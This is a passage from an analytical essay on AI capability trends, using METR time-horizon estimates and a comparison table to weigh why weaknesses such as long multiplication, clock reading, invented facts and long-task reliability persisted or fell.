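where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which P(t) is 0.8, which works out to h divided by 4^(1/β). When β is 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and when β is 2, it is half.

The formula matters for deciding whether this weakness resisted at all, because the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β and would not change if both horizons became ten times longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5, from August 2025, a 50% horizon of 214 minutes, and METR's May 2026 update gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at least 16 hours. The table shows what these horizons would imply if β were 1, a value chosen only for illustration.

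| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 214 minutes | 54 minutes | 2 minutes | 78% |
| 16 hours | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 94% |

On these assumptions, the failure rate on a one-hour task falls from 22% to 6% in less than a year, which is quick progress. But a customer who wants 99% reliability can still hand over only ten minutes of work. Whether the gap is closing depends on which of these measures we use.

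The 80% horizon has been measured less often than the 50% horizon. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon doubles about every 4.2 months. Estimates of the 50% horizon's doubling time published since METR's January figures are also roughly four months, so the two seem to grow at similar rates, with no sign that the 80% horizon is catching up.

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 80% horizon also depends on the assumed shape of the curve, because METR reads it off a fitted logistic curve. If real success rates fall more abruptly than that, as Wanda Hou and colleagues found for long additions with a different kind of curve, the 80% horizon could be wrong even when the 50% horizon is right.

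The evidence of targeting is again indirect. The training environments that Patel describes involve longer jobs than a contest problem, and developers clearly want to sell agents that finish their work. But practice on long tasks is harder to provide in bulk. R1-Zero learned from millions of attempts, and an attempt at a day's work takes far more time and compute than an attempt at an AIME question. A single verdict at the end also does not identify which of several hundred steps went wrong. Small transformers had the same trouble with the middle digits of a product.

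### Where each explanation fails

The table compares what each explanation would have led us to expect with the outcomes as of October 2026. "Right" and "wrong" refer to whether models would reach near-ceiling performance within about two years.

| Weakness | Outcome | Easy to check | Laboratories cared | Steps the model can already do | General progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication in a single pass | Slow | Wrong | Right | Right | Unclear |
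| Letter counting with written steps | Quick | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Final-answer contests | Quick | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Contest proofs | Quick | Wrong | Right | Unclear | Right |
| Proving false statements | Slow so far, then a jump | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Invented facts | Slow | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Reading clocks | Slow so far | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
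| Reliability on long tasks | Steady gains, no ceiling | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Right |

Of the explanations, verifiability fits the evidence worst. It fails on four weaknesses that persisted despite being easy to check (single-pass multiplication, false statements, invented facts and clocks) and on contest proofs, a weakness that fell quickly even though proofs are hard to check. Its defenders have a good reply for two of these. Questions with an answer key are easy to mark, but rewarding only right answers teaches a model to guess, and training only on provable statements teaches it to try to prove everything. In both cases the check was easy but rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the explanation applied only where developers train with an easy check of the behaviour we want, false statements and invented facts would no longer be exceptions. It would also be harder to test from outside,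 since developers rarely publish their rewards.

Laboratory attention as an explanation fits every case except letter counting and invented facts. But the evidence for several of the cases it fits is weak. We infer that developers neglected clocks and false proofs because they announced no work on them, and a company that tried and failed would have had little reason to say so. Invented facts are the only slow case with good evidence of effort, and years of effort did not remove the weakness. Kalai and colleagues would answer that developers cared more about leaderboards that reward guessing.

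The explanation based on steps fails on false statements. Gemini could often judge a statement false when asked, so rejecting it should have been a step it could do, but two rounds of self-criticism brought it only to 35%. The explanation fits clocks and birthdays better, because there the model lacks the first step. These cases are still weaker evidence than the multiplication experiments, which measured the steps directly.

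General progress does not explain the results on false statements and clocks, where models with stronger reasoning were sometimes no better or clearly worse, or on invented facts, where the most knowledgeable model is not the one that invents the least. It remains the best explanation for long tasks, if only because METR's horizons themselves measure general progress.

Clock reading is the hardest weakness for the verifier's law to explain, even in the law's improved form. Programs can generate unlimited clocks, each clock has one right answer, and guessing doesn't help. Clock reading may not remain a counterexample, though, because the best score rose from 13.3% to 50.1% in about a year or less, and the two-year limit for a collapse won't pass before 2027.
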